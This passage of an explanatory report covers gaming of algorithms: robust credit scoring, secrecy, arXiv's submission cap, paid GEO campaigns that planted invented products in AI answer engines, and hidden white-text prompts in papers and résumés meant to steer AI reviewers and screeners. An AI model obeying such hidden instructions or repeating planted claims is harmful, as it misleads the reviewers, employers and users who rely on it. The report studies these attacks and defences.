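A weight of 0.7 fits the current data best, so lowering it slightly barely worsens the fit, but it immediately reduces gaming and so makes the data more informative. The gain is small here, and most of the improvement over the naive rule comes from retraining. In a case like the simulation with three behaviours, anticipating gaming also helps the operator avoid the very bad early rounds.

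Sticking to the lower weight is the hard part. Once the operator uses 0.6 and people game less, the best weight in a new analysis of the data will be about 0.76. Raising the weight to that level brings back the gaming, and the operator ends up at 0.7 again. To stay at 0.6, the operator has to give up some accuracy that its own data show how to get.

A company that dominates its market, like Google in search, may be able to commit to using its data less than fully. A bank with many competitors probably can't, because a rival that uses the same data fully will predict better as long as borrowers' gaming depends on what banks in general do. Frankel and Kartik suggest that government intervention could improve matters in such markets. A scoring company that serves most lenders might also be able to make this commitment, as FICO did when it decided to give authorised-user accounts less weight.

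### Paying Kenyans to fool a phone app

Björkegren and colleagues also used their Kenyan experiment to test a rule that anticipates gaming. The app recorded how the 1,557 participants used their phones, but not what they said or wrote, and offered them a paid challenge each week. Some challenges rewarded a single behaviour, such as 3 shillings for each text sent, which let the researchers measure how hard that behaviour was to change. Later challenges paid up to 1,000 shillings, or roughly $10, for getting the app to predict, for example, a high income. Only some participants saw the formula used for the prediction.

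The standard formula for income rewarded outgoing calls and penalised outgoing texts. The researchers estimated that calls were about 17 times as hard to change as texts. The robust formula therefore kept most of the weight on calls and cut the weight on outgoing texts by almost three-quarters.

Across all the characteristics tested, the standard formula's typical error was $4.00 when the researchers kept it secret and $4.93 when they disclosed it, an increase of about 23%. The robust formula's error was $3.80 when secret and $4.31 when disclosed, an increase of about 13%. For a company deciding whether to replace a secret standard formula with a disclosed robust one, the relevant increase is from $4.00 to $4.31, or about 8%.

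The result is encouraging, but the formulas had little accuracy to lose. Phone use explained about 2% of the variation in income and even less of the variation in intelligence test scores, although it predicted overall phone activity well. Each of the four averages is based on 216 to 252 weekly challenges. Financial regulations also kept the researchers from making actual loans, so nobody knows whether the robust formula would have picked better borrowers.

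Operators that can't run such an experiment could ask people to estimate the costs. In the same study, 177 people, including academics, research assistants and online workers, did this. Their estimates were too low overall, but they were good at identifying which behaviours were harder to change, and their estimates had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured costs. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (Levanon and Rosenfeld, 2021) offers a more cautious approach, in which the operator picks the rule that does best under the least favourable costs it considers plausible. The paper also shows how to train neural networks on the responses the operator expects, instead of on the data people submitted before they had a reason to game.

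### Whether to keep the rule secret

Secrecy worked fairly well in Kenya. Participants who tried to look like high earners without seeing the formula tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, the opposite of what the formula rewarded. These changes were too uncertain to establish a pattern, but they don't suggest that people could guess the formula.

Companies often find it harder to keep their rules secret. Hardt and colleagues warn that rules leak and that outsiders can infer them from past decisions. In Germany, volunteers donated their own records to try to reconstruct the secret formula of SCHUFA, the country's main credit score.

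People's inferences may also be slightly wrong, which can hurt the operator. One example is the lender that sets its bar at 60 because deserving borrowers can raise their scores by ten points. A deserving borrower with a score of 52 who thinks the bar is 58 will stop at 58 and be rejected. Another with the same score who thinks the bar is 65 won't try, because 65 is out of reach. Both would have got the loan if the lender had published the bar.

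In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) call the accuracy lost by keeping a rule secret the "price of opacity." They estimated it using 20,222 loan applications to Prosper, an American website where people lend to one another. Their simulated applicants learned the rule from other people's applications and results. When applicants saw only a few examples each, a rule designed to withstand gaming was about nine percentage points less accurate if kept secret than if disclosed. With 4,096 examples each, far more than most borrowers could collect, the loss was still about four points. Applicants with few connections on the site had less to learn from, so they were more likely to miss loans they deserved.

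This seems to contradict the Kenyan result, in which the robust formula did better when kept secret. The difference may be that the Kenyan formula adjusted payments according to behaviour without setting a threshold, while the lending rule worked only if deserving applicants raised their scores enough to pass one. Secrecy is therefore most likely to backfire when an operator has raised its threshold in anticipation of gaming. The lending experiment is also limited because it simulated applicants' responses and used Prosper's risk scores in place of actual repayment. Ghalme and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy sometimes makes a rule more accurate.

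In 2025, Shao, Xie and Yang, in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, examined what happens when people know past rules but not the current one. University applicants are in this position when they can see last year's cutoff. In the model, people respond to an average of past rules in which each older rule counts d times as much as the one after it. Hiding the current rule can then multiply the operator's mistakes by about

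1/(1 − d)

in the worst case. If applicants have long memories, with d at 0.9, that is about ten times as many. Hiding the rule can also do more damage when many different kinds of people can make their records look the same.

These results are for the worst possible sequence of applicants, and they assume that a perfect rule exists and that the operator doesn't randomise, so they don't show that a typical university would make ten times as many mistakes. They still suggest that operators who frequently change their rules have more reason to announce the changes, because otherwise people will keep responding to old rules.

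### Checks, charges and penalties

Verification makes it harder to submit false data. It does little about true data that people have arranged to look good, since a bank statement will confirm that a borrower did pay the card early. It can also fail if people make the evidence real, as paid Amazon reviewers do by buying the product.

An operator can have outsiders do the checking. arXiv, a free online archive where researchers post papers before or alongside formal publication, has received a large number of AI-written review articles in computer science. According to The Decoder, it now relies on outside peer review for review and position papers in that field. This saves arXiv's volunteer moderators work, but authors have to wait for the outside review before posting.

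A charge also works on true data. If the phone-app lender charged $1 for each call it counted, the best response would fall from w/c to (w − 1)/c, and Grace would make two extra calls instead of four. Halving the weight would reduce her extra calls by the same amount, but a charge leaves the score as sensitive to calls as before. However, the lender can't tell which calls are extra, so Grace would also pay $50 for the ones she would have made anyway. Charges make more sense when ordinary users need only one or two of something and people gaming the system need thousands.

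Some operators can make a feature harder to game without adding a separate charge. Levanon and Rosenfeld give the example of a bank that counts applicants' credit cards and also issues cards itself. The bank can do this by changing its card fees or eligibility rules.

A penalty for gaming has little effect on honest people, provided the operator rarely punishes them by mistake. How well it deters gaming depends on the chance of getting caught. Taobao penalised 2.2% of the shops that Xu and colleagues had seen buying fake orders. At that rate, only a penalty worth more than about $4,500 would deter a seller who expects to gain $100 from gaming. Better detection lets the operator use smaller penalties, which do less harm when an honest person is punished by mistake.

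arXiv's recent experience shows how enforcement can become the bottleneck. In May 2026 it announced serious consequences for all the authors of a paper with unmistakable signs of unchecked AI output, such as invented references or a chatbot's leftover comments. Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) reported doubts about whether its staff could apply such rules on a large scale. Authors can also escape the rule by deleting the chatbot's comments, which takes much less effort than checking the paper.

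### Choosing between rules at random

Choosing between rules at random can make gaming unprofitable. Suppose a lender has two equally good rules, one based on card balances and the other on recent bank deposits. Gaming either rule costs a borrower 1.2, and being accepted is worth 2. If the lender always uses the same rule, gaming it is worthwhile. If the lender tosses a coin to choose the rule for each applicant, gaming one rule brings an average gain of only 1, which is less than the cost. Gaming both guarantees the gain of 2 but costs 2.4.

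*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) proves that the best random mixture of rules is never less accurate than the best single rule. This is true almost by definition, because a mixture can give one rule a probability of 100%. The paper also proves that the mixture is strictly more accurate if even the best single rule makes mistakes and there are two equally good rules that people can't game at the same time.

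The proof concerns accuracy, but applicants might care about other things. Two people with identical records can get different answers, which would be hard to justify to the one who was rejected. Someone who can easily reapply may also keep trying until the random draw favors them, so the operator would need to use the same rule each time that person applies.

### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

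A volume limit restricts how much any one person can submit, whether the submissions are good or bad. It is useful when producing another item takes almost no effort or money.

arXiv introduced such a limit on 1 October 2026. Each submitter can now send in two new papers per calendar month and have no more than three under consideration at once. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that before AI there was a practical limit to how fast people could write papers, and moderators had to restrain only the few who went far beyond it. Monthly submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and the latter produced almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris calls the cap a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation.

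Submissions rose anyway. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports about 42,000 submissions in October, roughly 4% more than in September. The average monthly increase over the previous two years was just under 3%.

The total didn't fall in the cap's first month, but it might have risen even more without the cap. The cap can affect only people who would have submitted three or more papers. If 1,000 people had each planned to submit five, it would have stopped at most 3,000 submissions. More people submitting one or two papers each could easily have made up for that. Comparing submissions per person before and after the cap would be a better test than comparing totals.

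Authors also have an easy way around the limit. The blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out the day after the announcement that it applies only to the submitter, so large collaborations could have different members submit their papers. A group of five can still post ten papers a month this way. Counting every paper against all of its authors would close the loophole, but it would also penalize professors whose students are productive.

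A high volume of papers doesn't prove gaming. Some prolific authors told Times Higher Education that there were good explanations for their output. Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties the pace of published science to moderators' available time, when AI lets researchers get real results much faster. Rejected papers also count towards the limit, so a mistaken rejection uses up one of an author's two places for the month. A cap makes the queue more manageable, but it holds back some productive researchers and doesn't improve the average paper.

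### Matching the response to the gaming

The table pairs common kinds of gaming with the response that seems to suit each best.

| Kind of gaming | Response | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Changing true data cheaply, such as a card balance | Give the data less weight | Competitors may use the data fully |
| Submitting false data, such as fake orders | Verify samples and penalise offenders | Weak if few people get caught |
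| Mass-producing items from one account | Charge for each item or limit the number | Hurts honest heavy users, and extra accounts get around a limit |
| Moving a live price together | React more slowly | Slower response to real changes |
| Gaming one of several equally good rules | Choose between the rules at random | Identical people get different decisions |
| Exploiting a gap in how a system pays | Change the payment | People may find another gap |

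Uber's switch to flat surge payments, which gave drivers less reason to refuse short trips, belongs in the last row. Secrecy has no row because it can delay most of these exploits but doesn't remove the reason to use them.

A per-person limit works better the harder it is to pose as someone else. Workers who placed fake orders on Taobao could buy an established account for 20 to 50 cents, so a cap on each account would have added very little to their costs. A cap would also do little about the template letters that borrowers use to dispute their debts, because thousands of people send the same letter but each may send only a few. The operator has to check whether each disputed debt is real, even if it has seen the same wording many times.

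## Pages published for AI answer engines to cite

Answer engines are AI systems, such as ChatGPT's search, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, that retrieve web pages and write one answer from them, usually with citations. Operators can limit or verify submissions only on systems they control, so they have less control over an answer engine's material, which comes from other companies' websites. Companies that want to appear in these answers now publish pages for the engines to find, a practice known as generative engine optimization (GEO).

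Getting AI answer engines to repeat a false claim can take very little work. Schneier (2026), in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a technology journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a fake ranking of reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with the journalist in first place. Within 24 hours, Google's Gemini app, AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating it, though Anthropic's Claude was not. The engines presumably found the page through web search rather than training data, despite Schneier's title, because developers don't retrain such models overnight.

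### From a question to a cited page

An answer engine first decides whether to search the web at all. If it searches, it turns the question into search queries, retrieves candidate pages and ranks them. A language model then writes an answer from the top few and attaches citations. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, breaks down a page's chance of a citation as

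P(cited) = P(engine searches) × P(page retrieved, if it searches) × P(page cited, if retrieved).

Suppose an engine searches for 40% of the questions in a category, retrieves a certain page in 10% of those searches, and cites the page half the times it retrieves it. The engine then cites the page in 2% of its answers. If rewriting the page raises the citation rate after retrieval from 50% to 60% but lowers the retrieval rate from 10% to 8%, the page's share of answers falls slightly, to 1.92%. Martinez describes a test on 171,003 documents in which rewriting the body text for AI reduced the pages' presence in the top 20 candidates by about 9% and their citations by 6%.

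In ordinary search, a page has to attract a click before it can persuade anyone. A page that an answer engine retrieves can influence people who never open it, so it doesn't need an attractive design or an audience of its own. In *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide the text used in generative engine optimization (GEO) into a part that resembles likely questions, which helps the engine find the page, and a part that moves the product higher in the answer. They also note that search engines label sponsored links, whereas promotion in a retrieved page can enter the answer without a label.

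### An invented protocol on ten engines

In March 2026, Liu, Hong and colleagues put 120 questions to ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok, Perplexity and six Chinese answer engines (*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, 2026). The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 websites. Baidu's engine, Wenxin, took 70.8% of its citations from its 20 most-cited sites, compared with 20.5% for DeepSeek. Some engines favoured their owners' sites. ByteDance's Doubao took 25.9% of its citations from ByteDance sites, 13.5 times the share those sites had on the other engines.

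On average, eight of the ten sites each engine cited most accepted posts from ordinary users. The researchers tried to register and post on 22 such sites, and 15 had low or medium barriers to both. The engine's operator decides which sites to cite, but control over who can post there belongs to the sites' owners, who have little reason to check whether a post would make good evidence for an AI's answer.

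To test whether a new post could get into the engines' answers, Liu and colleagues invented the Cactus Gravity Protocol, which had supposedly cut cavitation in fuel tanks by 94.7% in simulated microgravity. They published articles about it on nine sites that the engines often cited. Eight of the ten engines, all except Qwen and DeepSeek, cited at least one of the articles within seven days. The researchers also posted about an invented keyboard and about the real controversy over whether AI will replace junior programmers.

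| Topic | Engines that cited a post | Answers citing a post | Answers repeating a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented protocol | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| AI and junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

These percentages count only answers from the day an engine first cited a post on that topic onward, so they overstate the posts' success over the whole week, when 17.5% of 1,004 answers cited a post and 7.5% repeated a planted detail. A citation also didn't guarantee influence. Perplexity cited the protocol articles in 37% of its answers after the first citation but never repeated any planted details.

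The protocol was the easiest case because no other page on the web discussed it. An invented keyboard has to compete with real ones when someone asks what to buy. The three topics also differed in other ways, so the researchers don't claim that competition alone explains the gap. They tried ten more inventions, including a snack shop and a soymilk stall, with only three posts for each. Nine of the inventions appeared in the engines' answers. The engines apparently misread the name of the tenth, an aroma storage box.

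Deleting a false page may not remove it from the answers straight away. The researchers deleted their original articles after 11 days, and Doubao was still citing the protocol articles when the test ended four days later.

### Where to post, and how often

Liu and colleagues then compared the effect of the choice of site with that of the number of posts. For each of five little-known travel destinations, they wrote two articles with the same structure and length but conflicting claims. They put one on a site that the engines often cited and the other on a site rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited site appeared in answers first in all five cases.

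The researchers kept adding posts to the less-favoured sites to see how many it would take to get cited. The most successful of these sites needed 20 posts. A self-hosted WordPress site had no citations after a week, even with 40 posts. The hot-dog ranking was also on a personal website, but it had no competition, and search engines may already have indexed the journalist's site. Because the destinations, sites and claims all varied, these numbers don't show how many extra posts would make up for using a less-favoured site.

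Extra posts on a favoured site seemed to help, but with diminishing returns. On the Chinese portal Sohu, one article about an invented product led to 24 citations across the ten engines, five articles led to 65, and 20 led to 128, or about six per article. Each count was tested with a different invented product, so part of the difference could come from the products.

### A $14 order

Liu and colleagues also hired a GEO vendor to see whether someone with no technical knowledge could buy a place in an answer. They invented a research technique called PedoSAT and paid $14 for the vendor's cheapest option. Within 28 minutes of payment, the vendor had published 13 posts on five Chinese sites. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts on Sohu and repeated terms the researchers had made up.

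This was one order for one topic, and one engine was shown to have cited one of the 13 posts. PedoSAT also had no competition. The result shows that the service can work, but not how often it works or whether it could sell a product that has competition.

The vendor's accounts may be worth more than its writing. Toutiao, one of the five sites, accepts posts only from accounts with at least 1,000 followers and a record of attracting readers, so the researchers couldn't post there from new accounts, but the vendor published four posts there. Its accounts had posted about unrelated products before, so it could spread the cost of building them up over many clients.

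### Tracing a network of paid accounts

In *GEOHUNTER*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a Chinese vendor and used them to find a much larger operation. The vendor published the articles on the platforms Bilibili and 360kuai, from accounts that had also promoted other clients. The researchers searched for those clients' names, found more accounts promoting them, and repeated the process with those accounts' clients.

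An account counted as part of the network if it had been active since the start of 2025 and met at least one of three criteria: it promoted several clients, shared titles with another account promoting the same client, or posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts. On three platforms, 3,755 accounts qualified. The researchers analysed 1,985 of them, which had published 466,357 articles that appeared to be paid promotion.

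Both numbers depend on inference, because only 11% of the promotional articles named an identified client in the title. The researchers classified the rest by wording, with a machine-learning model, or by the account's history. One person checked 153 articles and agreed with 89% of the labels.

In a test on 72 accounts, the rule for accounts had a precision of 92.3%, meaning that 92.3% of the accounts it accepted belonged to the network. Accepting all 72 would have given a precision of 90%, because 65 of them belonged to the network. The rule rejected only two of the seven ordinary accounts.

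The evidence that many accounts worked together is stronger. The researchers found 363 pairs of accounts that repeatedly published the same titles on different platforms, typically 32 minutes apart. The median account on Bilibili had nine followers, so it was a poor way to reach human readers directly.

### What the placements achieved

In October 2026, Tang and colleagues asked nine answer engines which product or service to choose in categories that the network targeted, such as liver pills and road bikes. The engines cited 1,580 different pages that the researchers could retrieve, and accounts in the network had written 4.5% of them. Including apparent copies on other sites raises the share to 7.2%, and including every page that mentioned the client, even genuine coverage, raises it to 20%. The researchers chose questions that the network was trying to influence, so these shares don't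 describe AI citations in general.

A second set of questions covered 14 clients with long-running campaigns. Eight engines named the client in 52% of 334 answers and the category's leading brand in 68%. Nobody knows how often the engines would have named these lesser-known brands without the campaigns, so the seemingly good 52% doesn't show that the campaigns worked. The gap between the two rates is also uncertain, because with only 14 questions the data are compatible with anything from a 37-point deficit for the clients to a 7-point lead.

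Buying more articles didn't seem to help. The engines named the client in at least 79% of answers in five categories and at most 17% in four others, and clients with more placements didn't do better. A separate test of 40 clients also found no relationship. Brands that struggle to get noticed may buy more articles, which could hide a real effect, but the results still weaken the case for paying by the article. These findings don't contradict the Sohu test, which counted citations of inventions that nobody else was writing about.

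Martinez surveyed work up to July 2026 and found no technique that had a stable effect, over time and across engines, on whether a page gets found or on what customers do afterwards. The popular claim that GEO raises visibility by "up to 40%" comes from the paper that introduced the term. The researchers gave a model five pages, and adding quotations to one raised its position-weighted share of the answer from 19.3% to 27.2%. The model already had the page, so the result doesn't show that an engine would find it. In a later benchmark, only three of 54 combinations of technique and subject helped significantly, and the gains shrank as more pages used the same technique.

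Customers can easily mistake luck for success, because an engine's answer to the same question can change each time it is asked. *Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) put 200 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, asking each question 50 times for Germany and 50 times for the United States. Two answers from the same engine to the same question named different first items 32% of the time.

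Yet a common way to prove delivery is to ask an engine about a category before and after the work and check whether the client's brand has appeared, according to *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), a Beijing Youth Daily investigation. If an engine already names a brand in 30% of its answers, the brand will be absent before and present after in 21% of such tests (0.7 × 0.3), even if the vendor does nothing.

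### After the March 2026 broadcast

On 15 March 2026, Chinese state television's annual consumer-rights programme showed a generative engine optimisation (GEO) service getting AI assistants to recommend a smart wristband that didn't exist. The service had published promotional articles across the web, including ranked lists.

Ranked lists then became less common in the network that Tang and colleagues studied. On its main Bilibili accounts, the share of promotional articles with a ranking in the title fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026. The share with titles that asked a buyer's question, such as which brand is best, rose from 14% to 22%. The business didn't obviously shrink, since the number of accounts posting each month didn't fall after the broadcast.

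One bicycle brand's campaign changed later and much more abruptly. It had promoted a hierarchy of "one king and four queens" among bicycle makers, with the brand as king, and Wenxin repeated this in two of three answers. Rankings still made up 87 of the campaign's 118 articles from March to August, but 71 of its 80 articles in the first days of September were not rankings. Many of these warned readers that rankings or AI answers were misleading, then explained the brand's "real" standing.

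The network may have been hiding from regulators, who had published a bulletin criticising GEO marketing on 2 September, but Tang and colleagues don't conclude this because their only evidence is the timing. Clients may instead have started ordering different articles, perhaps because rankings had stopped working. The researchers had no similar network that missed the news for comparison, and they couldn't tell from the titles why somebody chose them. Of 135 accounts with enough articles before and after the broadcast, 81 reduced their share of rankings, but the median account changed little.

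### Why firms pay when all of them lose

GEO prices are low enough for small firms. Liu and colleagues surveyed 13 providers and found that advertised prices started at between $280 a year and $1,130 a month in China, and between $29 and $2,500 a month in the English-speaking market. Many sell monitoring and rewriting rather than mass posting. Beijing Youth Daily reports that newer and smaller brands in China are particularly keen on GEO because they can't afford big advertising campaigns and engines are less likely to mention them unprompted. Vendors also use GEO to promote themselves. When Tang and colleagues asked which GEO vendors were good, 21 of 25 answers named at least one that the network advertised.

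A firm may pay for manipulation even if it would prefer that nobody did. In a hypothetical example, two similar firms share $100,000 a month in profit from customers who follow AI recommendations. A campaign costs $10,000 a month and takes $25,000 from the rival, unless the rival runs one too, in which case the two cancel out.

| Firm A's monthly profit | Firm B does not manipulate | Firm B manipulates |
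|---|---|---|
| Firm A does not manipulate | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| Firm A manipulates | $65,000 | $40,000 |

The two firms face a prisoner's dilemma like that of drivers deciding whether to switch off their apps together, except that here cooperating means not manipulating the algorithm. Each firm earns $15,000 more by manipulating it, whatever the other does, so both manipulate it and earn $40,000 each instead of $50,000. They lose even more if customers stop trusting the answers.

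Firms that compete for years might do better. Martinez cites a 2025 model by Hu that treats attacks on answer engines as an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma and studies when the players cooperate. In the example above, suppose each firm would respond to a rival's campaign by manipulating forever. A firm that started a campaign would earn $15,000 more in the first month but $10,000 less in every later month, so a patient firm would hold off. But each firm would have to notice the other's campaign, which is hard when the articles don't reveal who paid for them. Cooperation would probably be even harder to maintain among dozens of sellers.

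A fine could also solve the problem if the expected penalty exceeded $15,000 a month. As with Taobao's fake orders, the fine would have to be very large if the chance of getting caught were low.

The dilemma disappears if the campaigns don't work, because then a firm that buys one only wastes $10,000. The evidence for lasting effects is weak, so some firms may be wasting this money without knowing it. A firm that sees its rivals buying articles may still not want to risk being the only one without them.

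### Reddit, Google and Chinese regulators

Human moderators, usually unpaid, do some of the enforcement. Reddit was the most-cited site on both Google AI and Grok in Liu and colleagues' data, so it is an obvious target. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reports that moderators of r/biohackers, a forum about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about hormone replacement therapy and peptides (short chains of amino acids, some of which are sold on the grey market). They said companies selling these products were covertly posting there so that chatbots would pick up the posts.

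The moderators also blamed a surge of interest in peptides and the use of AI to write posts, so covert marketing may be only part of the problem. The ban also stops honest users from starting discussions, and it covers only one forum, so sellers can move to another.

In June, Southern (2026) reported in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* that Google's spam policies now cover attempts to manipulate the AI answers in its search engine. Google can ignore or demote a page that breaks the rules, but it can't delete a post from Reddit. Its policy also doesn't bind ChatGPT or Doubao, which may keep citing the same page.

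China has gone further and treats undisclosed promotion as a legal problem. Its Advertising Law requires advertising to be recognisable as such, and a 2024 enforcement guide applies this to unlabelled online articles that promote products, so even an accurate article can be illegal if it hides that it is an advertisement. On 30 April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, began a campaign against the misuse of AI. Its September bulletin named malicious GEO marketing as a form of "data poisoning".

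Beijing Youth Daily found in June that the trade had never stopped and the March broadcast had made more people aware of it. Evidence is hard to collect, partly because an engine that repeats a false claim today may not repeat it tomorrow. Responsibility is also hard to assign, because the brand can blame the vendor, the vendor can say it only optimised some content, and the engine's operator can say it only collected what was on the web.

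Engines can also rely more on established publishers. An advertising association official told the newspaper that DeepSeek gives priority to government sites, brands' registered official sites and major state media, and treats unlicensed personal media accounts as high-risk. Consistent with this, DeepSeek cited none of the posts in Liu and colleagues' seven-day tests and had the lowest share of network-related pages in Tang and colleagues' study. But vendors already buy space on news sites, so stricter sourcing may mostly raise the price of getting cited. It also makes it harder for knowledgeable people without a media company to get cited.

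### Why the text alone gives little away

A paid article about a good product can look identical to an unpaid one. *GEO-Flag* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on the easier task of identifying texts rewritten to attract answer engines. Its collection of 3,200 texts included some that people or AI had optimised for this purpose and others only polished or written by AI without that aim.

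Many detectors seemed to be recognising AI writing instead of optimisation. Two general-purpose AI models and the commercial detector GPTZero each caught fewer than 8% of the texts that people had optimised by hand. Another commercial detector, Pangram, was far more likely to wrongly flag an unoptimised text if AI had written it.

Chu and colleagues improved on this by training a detector on pairs of texts. They trained it to raise a text's score when somebody had optimised the text, but to keep the score about the same when AI had only corrected the grammar and phrasing. This raised the detector's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, from 0.862 to 0.944 out of 1.

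They then ran the detector on 10,095 pages from Google Search and Gemini's search results and estimated that 8.9% were optimised, or 16.4% of those last modified in 2026. These estimates are probably too high. The published test scores imply that the detector wrongly flags about 4% of ordinary texts, so roughly 400 of the 898 pages it flagged would be false alarms. Correcting for these and for the optimised pages it missed would bring the estimate closer to 5%. The detector also wrongly flagged about 12% of ordinary AI-written texts but under 1% of human-written ones, so part of the apparent rise in GEO could just be a rise in AI writing.

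Tang and colleagues recommend looking at accounts instead, because copied titles and synchronised posts are less likely to be innocent than a single enthusiastic article. An engine could treat coordinated pages as one source, so 50 copies of a ranking would count only once. That would weaken a campaign like the bicycle maker's but wouldn't affect a lone false page like the hot-dog ranking.

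## How people exploit AI that screens, sells and drives

People who haggle with an AI shopkeeper or step in front of a robotaxi find out at once whether a trick works, while someone who publishes a page for an answer engine may never learn whether the engine used it. Researchers have measured how large numbers of people behave in online hiring and on the road, but the evidence on AI reviewers, shopkeepers and shopping agents comes mostly from small counts, office trials and laboratory tests.

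### Cover letters that cost nothing to write

Some job applicants have put instructions to screening software in their résumés, using white text that a human reader wouldn't notice. Lin (2025) mentions the practice in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* but doesn't say how common it is or whether it gets anybody hired. There is much better evidence on applicants who use AI to write letters that human employers read.

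A letter tailored to the job can be informative even if the employer doesn't care about the prose, because writing it takes effort. Economists call this a costly signal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tailored letter raises an applicant's expected earnings by $5. A good programmer, who understands the job at once, needs $3 worth of time to write the letter, while a weak one needs $8 worth. Only the good programmer writes one, so the employer can use the letter to tell them apart. When AI can write it for either of them with almost no effort, both send one, and the employer can no longer use it this way.

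Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for short online jobs. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, with 2.7 million applications. They had an AI model score each application on nine criteria, such as whether the applicant had read the details of the job post. An application nearly identical to another by the same person got no credit for tailoring. They measured effort by the time between opening the job post and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT was released.

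Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, tailoring an application one standard deviation better to the job raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as asking for $26 less, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Better-tailored applications took more effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After the release, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted completion. Among applications written with the site's own AI tool, introduced in April 2023, the better-tailored ones tended to take less effort. The average number of applications per job also rose from 29 to 63.

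Using AI to write the letter is gaming under this report's definition, even if the applicant only wants to save time, because it improves the letter without improving the applicant's ability. A programmer who would also use AI on the job is a harder case, since a good AI-written letter might be some evidence of how well they would do the work.

### Who gets hired without the signal

To estimate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert simulated the pre-ChatGPT market as if there were no written applications. Employers could see only prices and characteristics such as a worker's reputation on the site. They hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%. Better workers tended to have higher costs, so they lost out when they had to compete mainly on price.

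The simulation's assumption that AI makes letters completely uninformative may be too strong. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), another study of Freelancer.com, reports that the link between tailored letters and callbacks fell by 51% after an AI writing tool arrived. It also found no evidence of a change in overall matching rates or wages. This doesn't rule out a change in who gets hired, since an employer who picks a worse programmer still fills the job.

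A bigger uncertainty is how well employers can replace the lost information. *Signaling in the Age of AI* suggests that freelancing sites offer other credible signals and the damage could be worse in markets without them. But Galdin and Silbert estimate that what employers can see about a worker, including reputation, explains only about 3% of the variation in ability. They infer ability from a model of how workers set prices and spend effort, so an independent test of the workers' skills would help settle the question.

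Other experiments have found smaller effects. Columbia Business School describes experiments in which AI reduced evaluators' ability to distinguish skilled from less qualified candidates by 4–9%. In *Labor market signals* (2026), AI improved weaker applicants' letters the most but didn't get them more interviews, because it mainly improved standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters written by people.

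### Hidden instructions for AI reviewers

Some peer reviewers for journals and conferences now give the paper to a chatbot and ask it to draft the review. An author can exploit this by using white or microscopic text to hide an instruction to write a favourable review. The chatbot reads the hidden text along with the rest of the paper and may follow it, because language models don't reliably distinguish a document's contents from the user's instructions.

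In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that authors were doing this in papers on arXiv. Lin searched for typical phrases and found 18 such papers, one more than the newspaper had and a tiny share of the papers on arXiv. Lin found none on four other preprint sites or among published papers. The count of 18 is a minimum, because an author could include the instruction in the version sent to a conference and remove it before posting the paper publicly.

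It is also unclear how well the instructions worked. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tried one on a chatbot, which still mentioned weaknesses and would have rated the paper very highly even without the instruction. In Lin's test, hidden instructions made no difference when the reviewer explicitly asked for criticism. But Lin cites an experiment in which inserted text raised the average review score from 5.34 to 7.99, so better-designed instructions can have a large effect on some systems.

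Some people defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers. Lin rejects this argument because the instructions consistently favoured the author. An instruction to review a different paper would have exposed AI use just as well, without improving the author's chances.

### Conferences set the same trap

Conferences have since responded in different ways. For its 2026 meeting, AAAI, a large AI conference, began giving every paper an official AI-written review alongside the human ones. The AI review contains no score, and people still decide which papers to accept. ICLR, another AI conference, requires authors and reviewers to disclose their use of AI and rejects papers with extensive undisclosed AI use.

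The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) went further in 2026 and used the authors' trick on its reviewers. One of its two review policies banned the use of AI, and the other let reviewers put a paper into an AI system that protected its confidentiality. To catch reviewers who broke the ban, the organisers hid instructions in the submitted papers that would make an AI-written review contain telltale signs. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) stresses that a flagged review wasn't necessarily bad, only that the reviewer had written it with AI after agreeing not to.

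ICML requires most papers to have an author who reviews other submissions, so it could punish reviewers by rejecting their own papers. It rejected 497, about 2% of all submissions, according to Library Learning Space (2026). Lin's 18 papers involve a different behaviour, but hidden text benefits an author only if reviewers use AI, and evidently many do so even after promising not to. More reviewers probably broke that promise than were caught, since rewriting the AI's draft could have removed the telltale signs.

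Shah, who led ICML's use of hidden prompts to catch AI-written peer reviews, calls them "viable and feasible" in The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*. Another researcher, Atito, objects that they put too much blame on reviewers and leave the bigger problems of peer review unsolved. The penalty can also fall on co-authors who didn't write the offending review. The prompts will probably catch fewer people in future, because reviewers now know to look for them.

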